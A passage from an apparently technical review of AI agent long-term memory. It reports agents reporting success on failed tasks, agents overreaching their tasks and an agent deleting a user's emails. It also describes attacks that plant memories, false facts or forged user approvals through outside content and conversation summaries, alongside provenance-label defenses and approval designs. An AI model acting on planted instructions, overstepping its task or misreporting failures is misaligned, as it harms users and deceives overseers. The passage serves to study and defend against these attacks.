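Instructing the model to be careful also has mixed results. Pulipaka and colleagues told GPT-5.5 not to form memories from instructions in outside content, and it still saved 94.6% of the planted memories about conversation. Using an automated process to refine the instruction against attacks lowered the rate to 1.2%, but it rose to 15.2% when the researchers optimized the attack against the refined instruction. For Kimi-K2.6, the rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none in either case. Neither the original nor the refined instruction stopped the models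 from saving what users directly asked them to remember, so the refined instruction is worth using, but it isn't enough on its own.

A plain false statement is the hardest case. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added wrong answers to the memory used for a standard question-answering test, such as that the user has 15 playlists when the right number is 20. The entries contained no instructions and had not been optimized. They made up 1.2% of the stored material and lowered the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi's own four-stage filter, which caught 83% of ordinary prompt injections hidden in outside content, rejected none of the 360 false entries. Tuning the filter wouldn't fix this, because it would need the right answer to recognize that 15 is wrong.

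### Why authority has to come from the source

An attacker can make a statement sound plausible and repeat it as often as they like, so neither plausibility nor frequency should give it authority. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested both. A model that rated the reliability of statements from their wording gave confidently phrased false statements a score of 0.96 out of 1. In a simulation that used majority voting, ten false statements were enough to override four true ones from a trusted source.

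Singh's remedy is to cap the reliability r of each statement according to where it came from:

r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

When each source has a cap, confident wording cannot raise a statement above it. With the cap for outside content set at 0.2, even 50 false statements did not change the agent's belief.

If there are only two possible values, each new statement multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r/(1 − r). At r = 0.2, the factor is 0.25, so the agent becomes less convinced of a claim each time an outside source repeats it. This protects the agent against repeated lies, but it also makes a correct web page count as evidence against the truth. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a cap of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. With a cap of 0.5, outside statements would not change the odds, which seems more sensible, but the agent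 would still need another way to receive honest corrections.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, provides one. The software labels each memory when it is written, according to the channel it arrived through:

- Outside content has no authority to cause a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings.
- The agent's own notes can inform its answers, but can't authorize such an action.
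- The user's words and the output of trusted tools can authorize it.

Anything the agent derives from outside content stays labeled as outside content, even if the agent rewords it. An action based on outside content can go ahead only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that exact action. Two copies of the same web page don't count as independent sources. For example, an agent could pay an invoice to an account number from an email if both the company's supplier register and the bank confirmed the number.

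Louck compared labels based on origin with other defenses on eight models, mostly from 2025. Attacks that disguised their origin succeeded 68% of the time, both with no defense and when a model scored each memory for trustworthiness. None succeeded against labels based on origin. A model judge with a threshold strict enough to stop every attack also blocked every legitimate action, and a threshold that allowed every legitimate action let through 26% of the attacks.

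The zero follows almost directly from the design, since the software refuses any action that rests on outside content alone, so the effect on honest users is more informative. Louck reports no loss of legitimate actions among those backed by two trusted sources. Without the two-source rule, the share of tasks the agent could complete fell from 96% to 77%. Many useful facts have only one source, and the user has to approve actions that rely on them. Louck acknowledges that the labels also don't stop a false memory from biasing an answer.

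Under this criterion, outside content can suggest a standing rule but can't put one into force. The agent can keep the suggestion in quarantine, where ordinary searches don't find it, until the user confirms it. The page about logs would then, at most, lead the agent to ask the user a question. The agent can apply the same criterion again when it reads its memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a screen that drops a retrieved instruction unless its source is trusted, which gives the agent a second chance to catch instructions that the first check missed.

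Rehberger also recommends that users confirm new memories, but his Gemini demonstration shows that a "yes" somewhere in the chat isn't enough. The user has to see the rule and where it came from, and the software has to record the approval outside the text that the model reads.

### Summaries that erase the source

A label showing where content came from is useful only if it stays attached to that content. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, studied what happens when a model condenses a session into a short memory. If a web page recommends a workflow, the summary may describe it as the user's own. The model has then removed anything that looked like an attack, but it has also given the content more authority than it had before.

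This happened even when the attack seemed to fail. In one set of tests, where a small model (Qwen2.5-3B) wrote the summaries, the planted content led to a harmful action in only 8% of cases. But in 99% of cases, the summary presented that content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar, so a later request could still have triggered the harmful action.

Xu and colleagues propose that summarizing should never raise authority. A claim in a summary gets the authority of its least trusted source:

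authority(claim) ≤ min(authority of the sources that support it)

Suppose a summary says that the user deploys on weekdays and sends logs to an outside address, but the first claim came from the user and the second from a web page. The agent can turn the first into a rule but not the second, even though both are in the same sentence.

The software has to store these labels separately and check them before the agent acts. When the researchers only told the model to mention its sources in the summary, attacks still succeeded in 97% of one set of cases. With labels that the model couldn't edit and a check before each risky action, no attack succeeded, and nearly all the actions that users had confirmed still went through. *MemLineage* (2026) similarly attaches the label to the memory entry, so the label survives between sessions.

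These results depend on correct labels. When 20% of the labels were missing, the system treated the unlabeled memories as untrusted, and the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%. When 10% of the user confirmations were forged, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

Some software discards the record of who sent each message before a model is involved. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined how nine coding agents condense long conversations, the same step that lost Summer Yue's instruction not to delete anything. Five of them first merge the conversation into one block of plain text, so an attacker can make part of a document look like a message from the user. A false approval planted this way ended up in the summary as the user's own in 87–100% of tests. The attack never worked on the other four agents, which keep the sender of each message in a separate field that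 a document can't alter. In a live test, one of the vulnerable agents, pi, went on to run the attacker's commands about half the time.

Ordinary code, not a better model, accounts for the difference between 87% and zero. Dabirsiaghi also tried comparing everything a summary attributed to the user with the user's actual messages. This caught 77% of the false approvals, while a warning in the prompt stopped only 13–25%. The comparison also wrongly relabeled 2% of the legitimate content.

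Strict labels can also restrict a coding agent too much, because nearly everything it learns comes partly from files, web pages and error messages. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating everything derived from outside content as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

### Documentation the agent should follow

A project's documentation is the clearest case of outside content that an agent should follow. If the deployment guide in the user's repository says to clear the cache before building from the main branch, the user would be annoyed if the agent ignored this or asked for permission every time, even though the user didn't type the instruction.

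This fits the criterion if the user has given the guide authority, for instance by telling the agent to follow the project's instructions. The risk then depends on who can change the file. Dabirsiaghi describes three places where an attacker might plant text: a guide for new team members, the documentation of a software package the project uses, and a troubleshooting page on the web. Changing the team's guide requires permission to edit the repository, but anyone who publishes a package can write its documentation, and anyone can put up a web page. An agent that labels all three "documentation", or trusts every file on the user's computer, would treat a stranger's text like the team's own.

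The authority can also have limits. In the system that Xu and colleagues describe, the agent can look something up based on outside content alone, but it needs the user's confirmation to send data, spend money or change a password. Under a similar policy, the agent could follow the team's guide on branches and caches without asking. If the guide also included an instruction to send logs to an outside address, the agent would check with the user first, since someone may have tampered with the guide.

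Storing a pointer, such as "follow this project's deployment guide", may be better than copying the guide's instructions into memory. The source then stays visible, and the agent picks up the team's changes. It would also pick up an attacker's changes, so it should ask the user again if a new version calls for something riskier than the one they accepted.

Facts from outside content need fewer restrictions than rules. Karunanidhi tried to protect the agent's memory by ranking outside content lower in searches, but the original setting made no measurable difference. A much stronger penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most of the outside content was harmless and the answers came from other sources. When the correct answers themselves came from outside, that penalty pushed all of them out of the results, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many results can come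 from outside sources instead, but hasn't tested this. If an agent only stops outside content from creating rules, it can still find and read that content.

Outside advice can also become a rule after the agent has tested it. If a troubleshooting page says that old cached files cause a certain error, the agent can recreate the stale cache and base the rule on its own result. This works because the user already allows the agent to clear the cache. Testing advice to send logs elsewhere would only show that the logs arrived, not whether the user permits sending them.

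## Human approval and the rules current products use

An agent can test whether a rule works, but only its user can decide whether they want it. Most leading products save without asking first, sometimes show a notice, and leave the user to review what was saved in a settings page or a file.

### How each product saves

The table follows each maker's documentation as of late 2026. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant, Hermes is an open agent from Nous Research, and OpenClaw is the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails.

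| Product | Who proposes, and when | The person's part | Scope | Undo and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The user asks, or ChatGPT finds a detail useful | Inspects afterwards | The user's account, optionally one project | Correct or delete; saved memories don't expire |
| Claude app | The user asks, or Claude finds a detail useful during a chat | Inspects afterwards | The user's account, with separate memory for each project | Edit or delete by topic; deleting the chat doesn't remove the memory |
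| Claude Code, CLAUDE.md files | A person writes an entry or asks Claude to | Starts every save | One user, project or organization | Edit the file; no expiry |
| Claude Code, automatic memory | Claude expects a note to be useful later | Sees a notice, inspects afterwards | One repository on one computer | Edit or delete the file; no expiry |
| Claude "dreaming" | A developer starts a job on 1 to 100 past sessions | Can review the result before using it | One memory store | Discard the new store; the original stays as it was |
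| GitHub Copilot | Copilot learns something while working | May see a permission prompt; inspects afterwards | One user, or everyone who uses memory in a repository | Delete in settings; expires after 28 days without use |
| Gemini saved info | The user types an entry or asks Gemini to remember | Starts every save | The user's account | Edit or delete in settings |
| Hermes | The agent learns a preference, correction or procedure | Inspects afterwards; prior approval is optional | One profile | Edit or delete; the agent makes room when memory is full |
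| OpenClaw | A nightly job ranks recent notes | Inspects afterwards | One agent's workspace | Delete by source session; the software keeps the previous version |

Gemini's saved info holds only what a person has chosen to save. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes." But Gemini can also consult past chats, and an optional feature, Personal Intelligence, adds information from connected apps. A detail can therefore affect an answer without becoming an entry that the user could delete.

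ChatGPT's newer memory continually updates a summary of what it has learned, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details that ChatGPT still uses. A list of sources under a reply can show which chat or file contributed to it, but this list can be incomplete too. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention a detail less often but doesn't delete it. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any other copies in files or connected apps.

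Claude's app used to summarize conversations after they ended. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it now saves topics during the chat, so a deadline that moves in one conversation is up to date in the next. Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics unless the user turns them on, and it then shows a notice each time it saves one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. These limits protect the user's privacy, but they don't cover a preference that could do damage if Claude misapplied it, such as "accept every invitation."

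Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps the instructions people write in CLAUDE.md files separate from the notes Claude writes in its automatic memory. If a user types "always use pnpm, not npm" (two tools for installing code packages), Claude saves this to automatic memory and adds it to a CLAUDE.md file only if the user asks. Automatic memory stays on one computer, while a project's CLAUDE.md is part of the shared code, so colleagues can review changes to it. Anthropic says Claude treats both as context and may not follow them strictly. A user who wants to block an action whatever Claude decides needs a hook, a command that the software runs at a fixed point.

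Copilot does much of its checking when it uses a memory. It stores each fact about a repository with citations to the code that supports it, and compares them with the current code before relying on the fact, according to GitHub. A memory can be outdated or wrong if it records, say, a logging convention that a team tried in one branch and never merged. GitHub (2026) considered cleaning up such memories in the background, but judged that this would be complex and expensive and that Copilot would still have to reconcile the facts with the code when it read them.

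This works well for facts that the code can confirm. It can't work for a preference, where Copilot has to judge for itself whether it still applies. It would also help little with a rule like "clear the cache before deploying", unless some file in the repository explained why.

Copilot can save a repository fact from one person's session and share it with every contributor who uses its memory in that repository. These facts can come only from the work of people who can edit the repository. Since May 2026, the permission prompt for saving a memory has stated whether it will be a personal preference or a fact visible to all contributors, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). If a user tells Copilot to forget a memory, Copilot only votes it down, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. To delete a memory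 permanently, a user must go to GitHub's settings and, for a repository fact, have administrator access.

### What counts as enough to save

These products would handle the failed deployment differently. Claude Code's automatic memory is supposed to skip debugging fixes, so it shouldn't save the cache rule. Hermes might save the rule as a skill after one episode, because Nous Research's *Skills System* lists hitting errors and then finding a path that works as one of the occasions for writing a skill.

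Anthropic advises people to add an entry to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they type a correction they also typed last session. This convention suits corrections well, since a user who repeats an instruction in a new session probably means it to last. It is weaker for lessons about causes, as the experiment with one-episode and two-episode rules showed. A development team could require stronger evidence before it accepts a technical rule, such as two independent runs or one deterministic reproduction (for example, restoring the stale cache).

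OpenClaw has the most explicit threshold. During the day the agent writes short-term notes, and at 3 a.m. a scheduled job decides which of them to move into MEMORY.md, the agent's long-term memory file. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* gives the weights for scoring each note:

score = 0.30 × relevance + 0.24 × frequency + 0.15 × query diversity + 0.15 × recency + 0.10 × consolidation + 0.06 × conceptual richness

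Relevance is how well the note has matched the searches that found it, and frequency is how many times it has come up. Query diversity is the number of different searches that found it, consolidation is higher for notes that recur over several days, and conceptual richness depends on how many topic tags the note has. The job can also add a small boost for notes that its earlier phases picked out. By default, a note needs a score of at least 0.75, three recalls and three different searches, according to OpenClaw's *Memory*. The job excludes notes from untrusted sources before ranking.

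None of these signals measures whether the agent did better when it followed the note. Suppose a team has three more failed deployments in two weeks, and the agent finds the note about the cache each time. The note could qualify for promotion even if clearing the cache never helped again. The score is a sensible way to choose notes for a file that the agent reads often, but a wrong note about a common problem will score well too.

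OpenClaw limits the damage from a bad nightly rewrite. It rejects any rewrite that drops more than a quarter of the existing entries, saves the previous version of the file, and lists highlights of the changes in a diary. The limit applies to each rewrite separately, so five in a row could still remove about three quarters of the original entries (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%). A user who runs the promotion command by hand gets a preview and has to add an option to apply it, but the nightly job, which is on by default, applies its changes without that step.

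### How people handle approval requests

Hermes has a write-approval setting that makes the agent propose each memory and wait for the user to approve or reject it. The setting is off by default, so the agent saves memories without asking, including during a background review after the user's turn. The user sees a line such as "Memory updated" unless they choose a more detailed notice, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*.

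The protection the setting gives depends on how carefully people answer. The closest experiments asked people to approve an agent's actions, not its stored rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent that tried seven actions that went beyond its task. People who decided case by case approved 40.3% of these actions (96 of 238). A second group, using an automatic mode that still sent all seven actions to the user, approved 46.1%.

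A third group wrote standing policies in advance. In the initial randomized sample of 94 people, these policies blocked about 35% of overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for case-by-case approval, a difference of 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 40). The policies increased completion of the actions the task required by only 3.8 points.

Only 16 of the 94 people were in the policy group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is still worrying for standing rules, because someone who approves a candidate rule, much like someone who writes a policy, has to decide about future actions without seeing any of them. People approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their policies sent back to them. This figure includes only the actions that each policy happened to send back, so it doesn't show that writing a policy makes people careless.

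Frequent approval requests probably make people less careful. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt told the user too little to judge the action. A few reports had both problems. The reports can't show how often review works, because people don't report mistakes that a prompt prevented.

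Fatigue can also make past approvals weaker evidence of what a user wants. If a user has agreed ten times to skip the tests, the agent may propose always skipping them. But if the user clicked "yes" out of habit each time, the ten approvals are little more evidence than one.

### What an imperfect reviewer adds

The earlier calculation for asking the user assumed that they always answer correctly. Let a be the chance that a reviewer approves a wrong rule, and r the chance that they reject a right one. As before, p is the probability that the rule is right, B and H are its total benefit and harm, and c is the cost of asking. Asking is better than saving silently if

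(1 − p)(1 − a)H > prB + c

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when they turn down a good rule, plus the time they spend. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of a rule that would save ten minutes in total. Suppose also that a is 40%, roughly the rate in the case-by-case group, r is 5%, and answering takes ten seconds.

If a wrong rule would waste five minutes, the review prevents 18 seconds of expected harm but takes 37 seconds, so the agent should save the rule without asking. If a wrong rule would waste ten hours, the review prevents 36 minutes of expected harm and is clearly worthwhile. But the remaining expected harm is 24 minutes, while the expected benefit is less than nine, so the agent would do better to drop the rule or collect more evidence before showing it to anyone.

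In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the strict policy left 46 unsafe memories for human reviewers to catch. If reviewers approved these at the 40.3% rate, they would let through 18 or 19, about half as many as the loose policy promoted with no review. The comparison is rough because judging a memory may be easier or harder than judging an action.

People can judge candidates fairly consistently when they have the evidence in front of them and time to read it, as the annotators in the MemBubble study did, but someone answering an approval prompt in the middle of a task has neither.

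### What a reviewer needs to see

A short approval request can leave out much of what the user is agreeing to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. A proposed rule such as "Clear the cache before deploying" has the same problem, because it doesn't show which projects it covers or how little evidence supports it. The table suggests what an approval screen could include for a narrower version of the rule.

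| Item | For the cache rule | What it helps the reviewer catch |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | "If a deployment fails and the cached files are older than their sources, clear the cache and retry" | Wording that goes further than the episode |
| Source | The agent's own observation; the user didn't ask for it | Outside text posing as the user's wish |
| Supporting episodes | One failure and one successful retry on March 12, with a link to the log | Thin or contradictory evidence |
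| Scope | This repository, for all contributors | One person's habit becoming the team's rule |
| A case where it doesn't apply | A deployment that fails because a password has expired | A condition that is too broad |
| Way to undo it | Delete the entry; the next build recreates the cache | Effects that nobody can reverse |

Current products supply parts of this. Copilot shows the scope in its prompt and stores the sources of its memories as citations, which may include the user's own words. Hermes shows the full text of a short memory, along with any existing entry the proposal would change. It won't apply an approved change if that entry has changed in the meantime, so the user doesn't approve one text and get another. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from an action, so that people don't treat all actions of the same type as equally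 risky.

Hermes's guidance on skills, however, discourages including the evidence behind a rule. Skills are meant to contain "lessons, not logs", without dates, incidents or quoted conversation, because "the rule has to stand without the story behind it." That keeps skills short and easier to reuse, but it also removes the details a reviewer would need to notice that the rule came from a single retry. The WikiTrace design avoids this conflict by keeping the lesson short and linking it to the log.

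The case where the rule doesn't apply may be the most useful item for a reviewer, who might otherwise approve a broad rule without thinking of an exception. An agent that has tested the rule may already have such a case. In the FGSE experiments, a rule about rescheduling failed when the user wanted a second calendar event. That example would have given a reviewer an obvious reason to ask for a narrower rule.

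The approval screen should let users ask for a narrower rule. A yes-or-no prompt forces someone who thinks "yes, but only in this project" to accept too broad a rule or reject a useful one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that some, including the coding agent Devin's, let a reviewer attach comments or changes to an approval. Hermes's commands for pending memories can only approve or reject them, so a user who wants a narrower rule has to edit it afterwards or dictate a new one.

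Rules that look harmless separately can be harmful together, and a reviewer may not notice without seeing them side by side. For example, a rule that collects logs and a rule that uploads reports might each be fine, but together they could send out private data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen for actions. The screen links each request to related earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. A chronological log contains the same facts, but the reviewer has to find the connection without help.

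### Every item, consequential items, or batches

Having the user approve every item protects best against rules they never wanted, provided they keep reading the items. It also causes missed promotions. Nous Research's troubleshooting guide covers the complaint that Hermes promised to remember something and then forgot it. One possible cause is that the user had turned on write approval, and the memory was still waiting for a review they didn't know about.

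There is a strong case for automatically saving most of what these products store. An entry recording the user's operating system or preferred programming language saves a little time whenever it is right. If it is wrong, the user usually notices and can correct it in a sentence. Few people would want to approve twenty of these a week, and saving them automatically lets users focus on the few candidates that deserve their attention.

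An agent can therefore ask a person about only the consequential items. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate for actions. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then approves anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could reverse it. In the deployment example, the gate would reject the rule about sending logs to a stranger, approve the narrow cache rule, and send the rule about skipping the tests to a person. Breadth should count too, so a rule for the whole team would go to a person even if the same rule for one user would not.

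A rule's text may not reveal its consequences, so any such gate would pass the note about skimming novels that led an agent to check a product catalog less carefully. The software therefore also has to check consequential actions when the agent takes them, as the Grounding Layer does. Codex, Copilot's agent mode and a restricted version of Claude Code already have a boundary where these checks could happen. The agent works freely inside a closed-off environment and has to ask for approval only when an operation would reach outside it.

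An agent can also ask for approval when its confidence is low, which Microsoft's Agent Framework supports. This is a weaker filter for standing rules, because an agent that has misread the user may still be confident.

Batch review interrupts people less and lets them see duplicates and contradictions side by side. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a dreaming process that makes this safe by leaving the original memory store unchanged. The job reads that store along with up to 100 past sessions and writes a separate new store. A developer can compare the two, then attach the new store to future sessions or discard it. But this review is optional, and a program could attach each new store as soon as it was ready.

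Batches delay useful rules, and by the time the user reads a rule they may have forgotten the episode behind it, which makes the link to the log more important. Batches also make careless approval easier. Hermes has a command that approves all waiting memories at once, and a user with forty of them will be tempted to use it. It would be safer to limit that command to minor items and make the user open each consequential one.

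The size of the memory determines whether a person can realistically review all of it. Hermes limits its two memory files to 3,575 characters in total, or roughly 15 to 25 entries, which a user can read in about three minutes. Its skills are separate and can be much longer. Claude Code loads up to 200 lines of its memory index at the start of each conversation, and the index points to more detailed files. Few users will keep reading all of that every month. Claude Code also has an audit command for its hand-written instructions. The command looks for outdated or conflicting entries and proposes edits, but changes nothing until the user agrees.

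## Correcting and withdrawing rules already in force

Some bad rules will get past every test and reviewer. The harm they do depends on how long they stay in force, so an agent can accept rules on weaker evidence if someone finds its mistakes quickly.

Suppose an agent uses a flawed rule 50 times a day. Each correct use saves a minute, but the rule is wrong in 10% of uses, and each error takes 20 minutes to fix. The five daily errors take 100 minutes to fix, while the 45 correct uses save 45 minutes, for a net loss of 55 minutes a day.

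| Time until someone finds the flaw | Errors | Net loss | Probability of soundness needed to adopt the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10 | 1.8 hours | 2% |
| 30 days | 150 | 27.5 hours | 25% |
| Never (100 days of use) | 500 | 92 hours | 52% |

The last column assumes that a sound rule stays useful for 100 days. Let q be the probability that the rule is sound, G the daily gain if it is, T the number of days it stays useful, L the daily loss if it is flawed, and D the number of days until someone withdraws it. Adopting the rule pays if qGT exceeds (1 − q)LD, which is to say if

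q > LD / (GT + LD)

If nobody ever finds the flaw, D equals T and the threshold becomes L/(G + L). This has the same form as the earlier threshold, H/(B + H), which didn't account for withdrawing a bad rule.

Catching the flawed rule within two days is a realistic target if the software counts errors. The rule has a 75% chance of making at least four errors in a day, so a limit of four errors a day would catch it by then about 94% of the time. A rule that is wrong in only 2% of uses would also reach that limit about once every 56 days. When a rule reaches the limit, the software should therefore suspend it for review rather than delete it.

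### Rules that prevent their own correction

Counting errors doesn't work for a rule that tells the agent to avoid something. Suppose a search tool times out twice while its server is overloaded, and the agent stores the rule "this tool never works" and switches to a slower workaround. The server recovers that afternoon, but the agent doesn't call the tool again, so it never sees a result that contradicts the rule. Du calls this a form of confirmation bias. The same problem explains why the agent in *CaliMem* never retried rebalancing.

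In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents, each on its own simulated island, for 30 hours with no assigned task and with text files as their only lasting memory. One agent wrongly wrote that its "Place" command couldn't stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead. The researchers later asked it to build the tallest tower it could, both with its notes intact and with every mention of this belief erased. It scored significantly higher without the belief.

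Another agent had noted that a rock couldn't be placed. The agent later happened to try again at a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the highest point on the island. The agents rarely deleted notes, so a false one could easily last until an agent disproved it by chance.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, try to prevent the problem when the agent writes the note. After several timeouts, their system can store both "the tool has failed" and "the tool is temporarily limiting requests", each with its own probability p. New supporting evidence of strength Δ raises that probability to

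1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

with a maximum of 0.99. Evidence for a competing explanation cuts it to 0.25. If "the tool has failed" has reached 0.9, one successful call is therefore enough to put it in serious doubt. The agent also sees both explanations whenever it retrieves the memory, which gives it a reason to try the tool again. But the system doesn't require a retry, and the probability doesn't fall with time, so an agent might still avoid a tool that it considers 90% likely to be broken.

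Retrying the tool on a schedule is a more reliable remedy. Suppose the workaround adds five minutes each time, the agent uses it ten times a day, and a failed call to the tool takes 30 seconds. One retry a day is worthwhile if the chance that the tool works again is above 1%. The agent can also double the wait after each failure, retrying on days 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31.

An expiry date has a similar effect, because the agent goes back to using the tool normally once the rule lapses. Du suggests retiring reflections that nobody has validated within a set period, and lowering confidence in a belief when no new evidence confirms it. The period should run from the last confirmation, not the last use. GitHub Copilot's memories expire after 28 days without use, and Nous Research's Hermes archives skills that have gone unused for a long time. Expiry based on use reduces clutter, but the agent would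 use the rule about the search tool every time it avoided the tool, so the rule would never expire. A correct rule for preparing the annual accounts would lapse long before the agent needed it again.

Retrials and expiry suit rules that the agent inferred from outcomes. They are dangerous for a rule that guards against a rare disaster, such as "run the tests before every release". The tests may find nothing in a hundred releases, and an agent that treated this as evidence against the rule would drop it before the release where the tests would have caught a serious bug. If the user gave the agent such a rule, only the user should withdraw it.

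### Rules that go out of date

A rule can be correct when the agent learns it and become wrong later. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored an event's participants in a field called "attendees", and the other in a field called "guests". An agent completed one task and then a similar one, on either the same version or the other. The services accepted outdated requests without an error message, so the agent could create a meeting with no participants and not know it.

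In some tests, the documentation left out what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the highest. In those tests, agents with no experience succeeded on 63% of tasks, agents with current experience on 100%, and agents with outdated experience on 23%. With complete documentation, agents with no experience succeeded on 88–100% of tasks and agents with outdated experience on 26–49%. Agents with outdated experience and complete documentation failed 348 times, and in 347 of those cases they reported that they had done the task. A tally based on the agents' own reports would count nearly all of these failures as support for the outdated rule.

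When those agents still had the earlier task in their conversation, their success rate was 53 percentage points lower with outdated experience than with current experience. The gap was 20 to 30 points when they kept their experience in persistent memory instead.

Telling the agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to check the stored result after each change raised it to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. These checks more than doubled the number of model calls. An agent could make fewer calls by checking only a sample of results. If it checked one in ten uses of the flawed rule from the earlier example, it would make five checks a day and find its first error after two days on average. Real changes may be easier to notice than these, since some produce error messages.

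Once the software has evidence that a rule is out of date, it can withdraw the rule automatically. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested a system that does this. Each stored item has a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value, which is the current claim. For example, the key might be "cleaning up sales spreadsheets" and the value "use tool A". The system counts the observations that support the item and those that conflict with it, and uses Laplace's formula to estimate whether it is still valid. It retires the item if either of these conditions holds:

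- The estimate is below 0.3 after at least five observations.
- There are at least three recent outcomes for that key, and fewer than 34% of them were successes.

The second condition lets the system retire items much faster. An item with 20 successes would need 49 failures to bring its estimate below 0.3, but two failures in its last three uses can be enough to retire it under the second condition. A retired item goes into an archive that ordinary searches don't cover, and the system can restore it if the evidence changes again.

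Partway through the main test, the correct tool for each kind of task changed without announcement. The table shows the average success rate after the change, over 50 runs.

| Memory | Success after the change |
|---|---|
| Keeps every item active (append-only) | 0.21 |
| Replaces an item when a new value succeeds | 0.21 |
| No memory | 0.31 |
| Clears all memory after detecting failure | 0.80 |
| TEPA | 0.95 |
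| TEPA without retirement | 0.21 |

Append-only memory was worse than no memory because the agent kept retrieving the old tool. Replacing old items didn't solve this because that system stored only successes. An agent that kept using the old tool had no success with the new one to store, so nothing replaced the outdated item. TEPA made most of its errors in the first few tasks after the change, before it had enough evidence to retire the old item.

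These results come from favorable conditions. Fixed programs chose the actions instead of language models, and the researchers defined the keys in advance. A real agent would have to recognize when differently worded notes are about the same thing. On EvoPathBench, where the evidence was much noisier, no memory design showed a statistically significant ability to revise its rules.

The benefit also depends on how the agent learns of a change. In a test where the new facts appeared directly in the text, overwriting the old ones scored 0.89, the same as TEPA. In a test with changing user preferences, the version of TEPA that tries out items before promoting them did about as well overall as an agent with no memory. Automatic retirement seems most useful when the agent has to infer a change from its failures.

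When a new rule replaces an old one, retiring the old rule is safer than keeping both. In *MemSyco-Bench*, an outdated memory could still influence an agent's answer even when the agent recognized the newer one.

### How repeated rewriting damages rules

An agent can also try to correct a rule by rewriting it, but each rewrite may introduce a new mistake. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this using only successful episodes or correct solutions, so bad evidence couldn't explain any bad lessons.

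In their clearest test, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from 19 ARC puzzles that it had already solved without memory. In one condition it wrote lessons from all the puzzles at once, and in the other it updated its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it still solved every puzzle in the first condition but only about 54% in the second. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, which conflicts with the results in the body.)

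The fall from 100% probably exaggerates the damage. The researchers had chosen puzzles that the model solved the first time, and it would fail some of them on a rerun by chance. In ten repeats, accuracy averaged 70% with lessons written all at once and 56% with continual updates. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, accuracy still fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten, even though the model learned from correct solutions.

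Stronger agents had the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent inspect, revise and delete its own memory, accuracy rose and then fell with all four models they tried. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58% and then fell to 48%, so memory still helped, but less than at the peak.

A model judge sorted the faulty memories from ScienceWorld, the set of text-based science tasks, into three kinds. The last column gives an invented example of each kind for the cache rule.

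| Kind | Example from the study | Why it fails | Equivalent for deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too general | Changing the state of a substance may require a lighter, fire or oven | Some of these tasks involve freezing | "Clear every cache when anything fails" |
| Too specific | Test "unknown substance B" in a circuit before sorting it | The next substance may have another name | "Clear the cache if the March 12 build fails" |
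| Useless | The correct container or setup may help with boiling | It doesn't identify the container or setup | "Make sure the build environment is right" |

Rules of the second and third kinds rarely produce errors that would count against them, so an error count won't remove them. But they take up space in the context window and can crowd out better rules, so the agent also needs to check whether each rule still improves its results.

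Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do after each puzzle to find out which part of the updating caused the damage. The table gives the model's accuracy on held-out puzzles after 400 steps.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons but not change them | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
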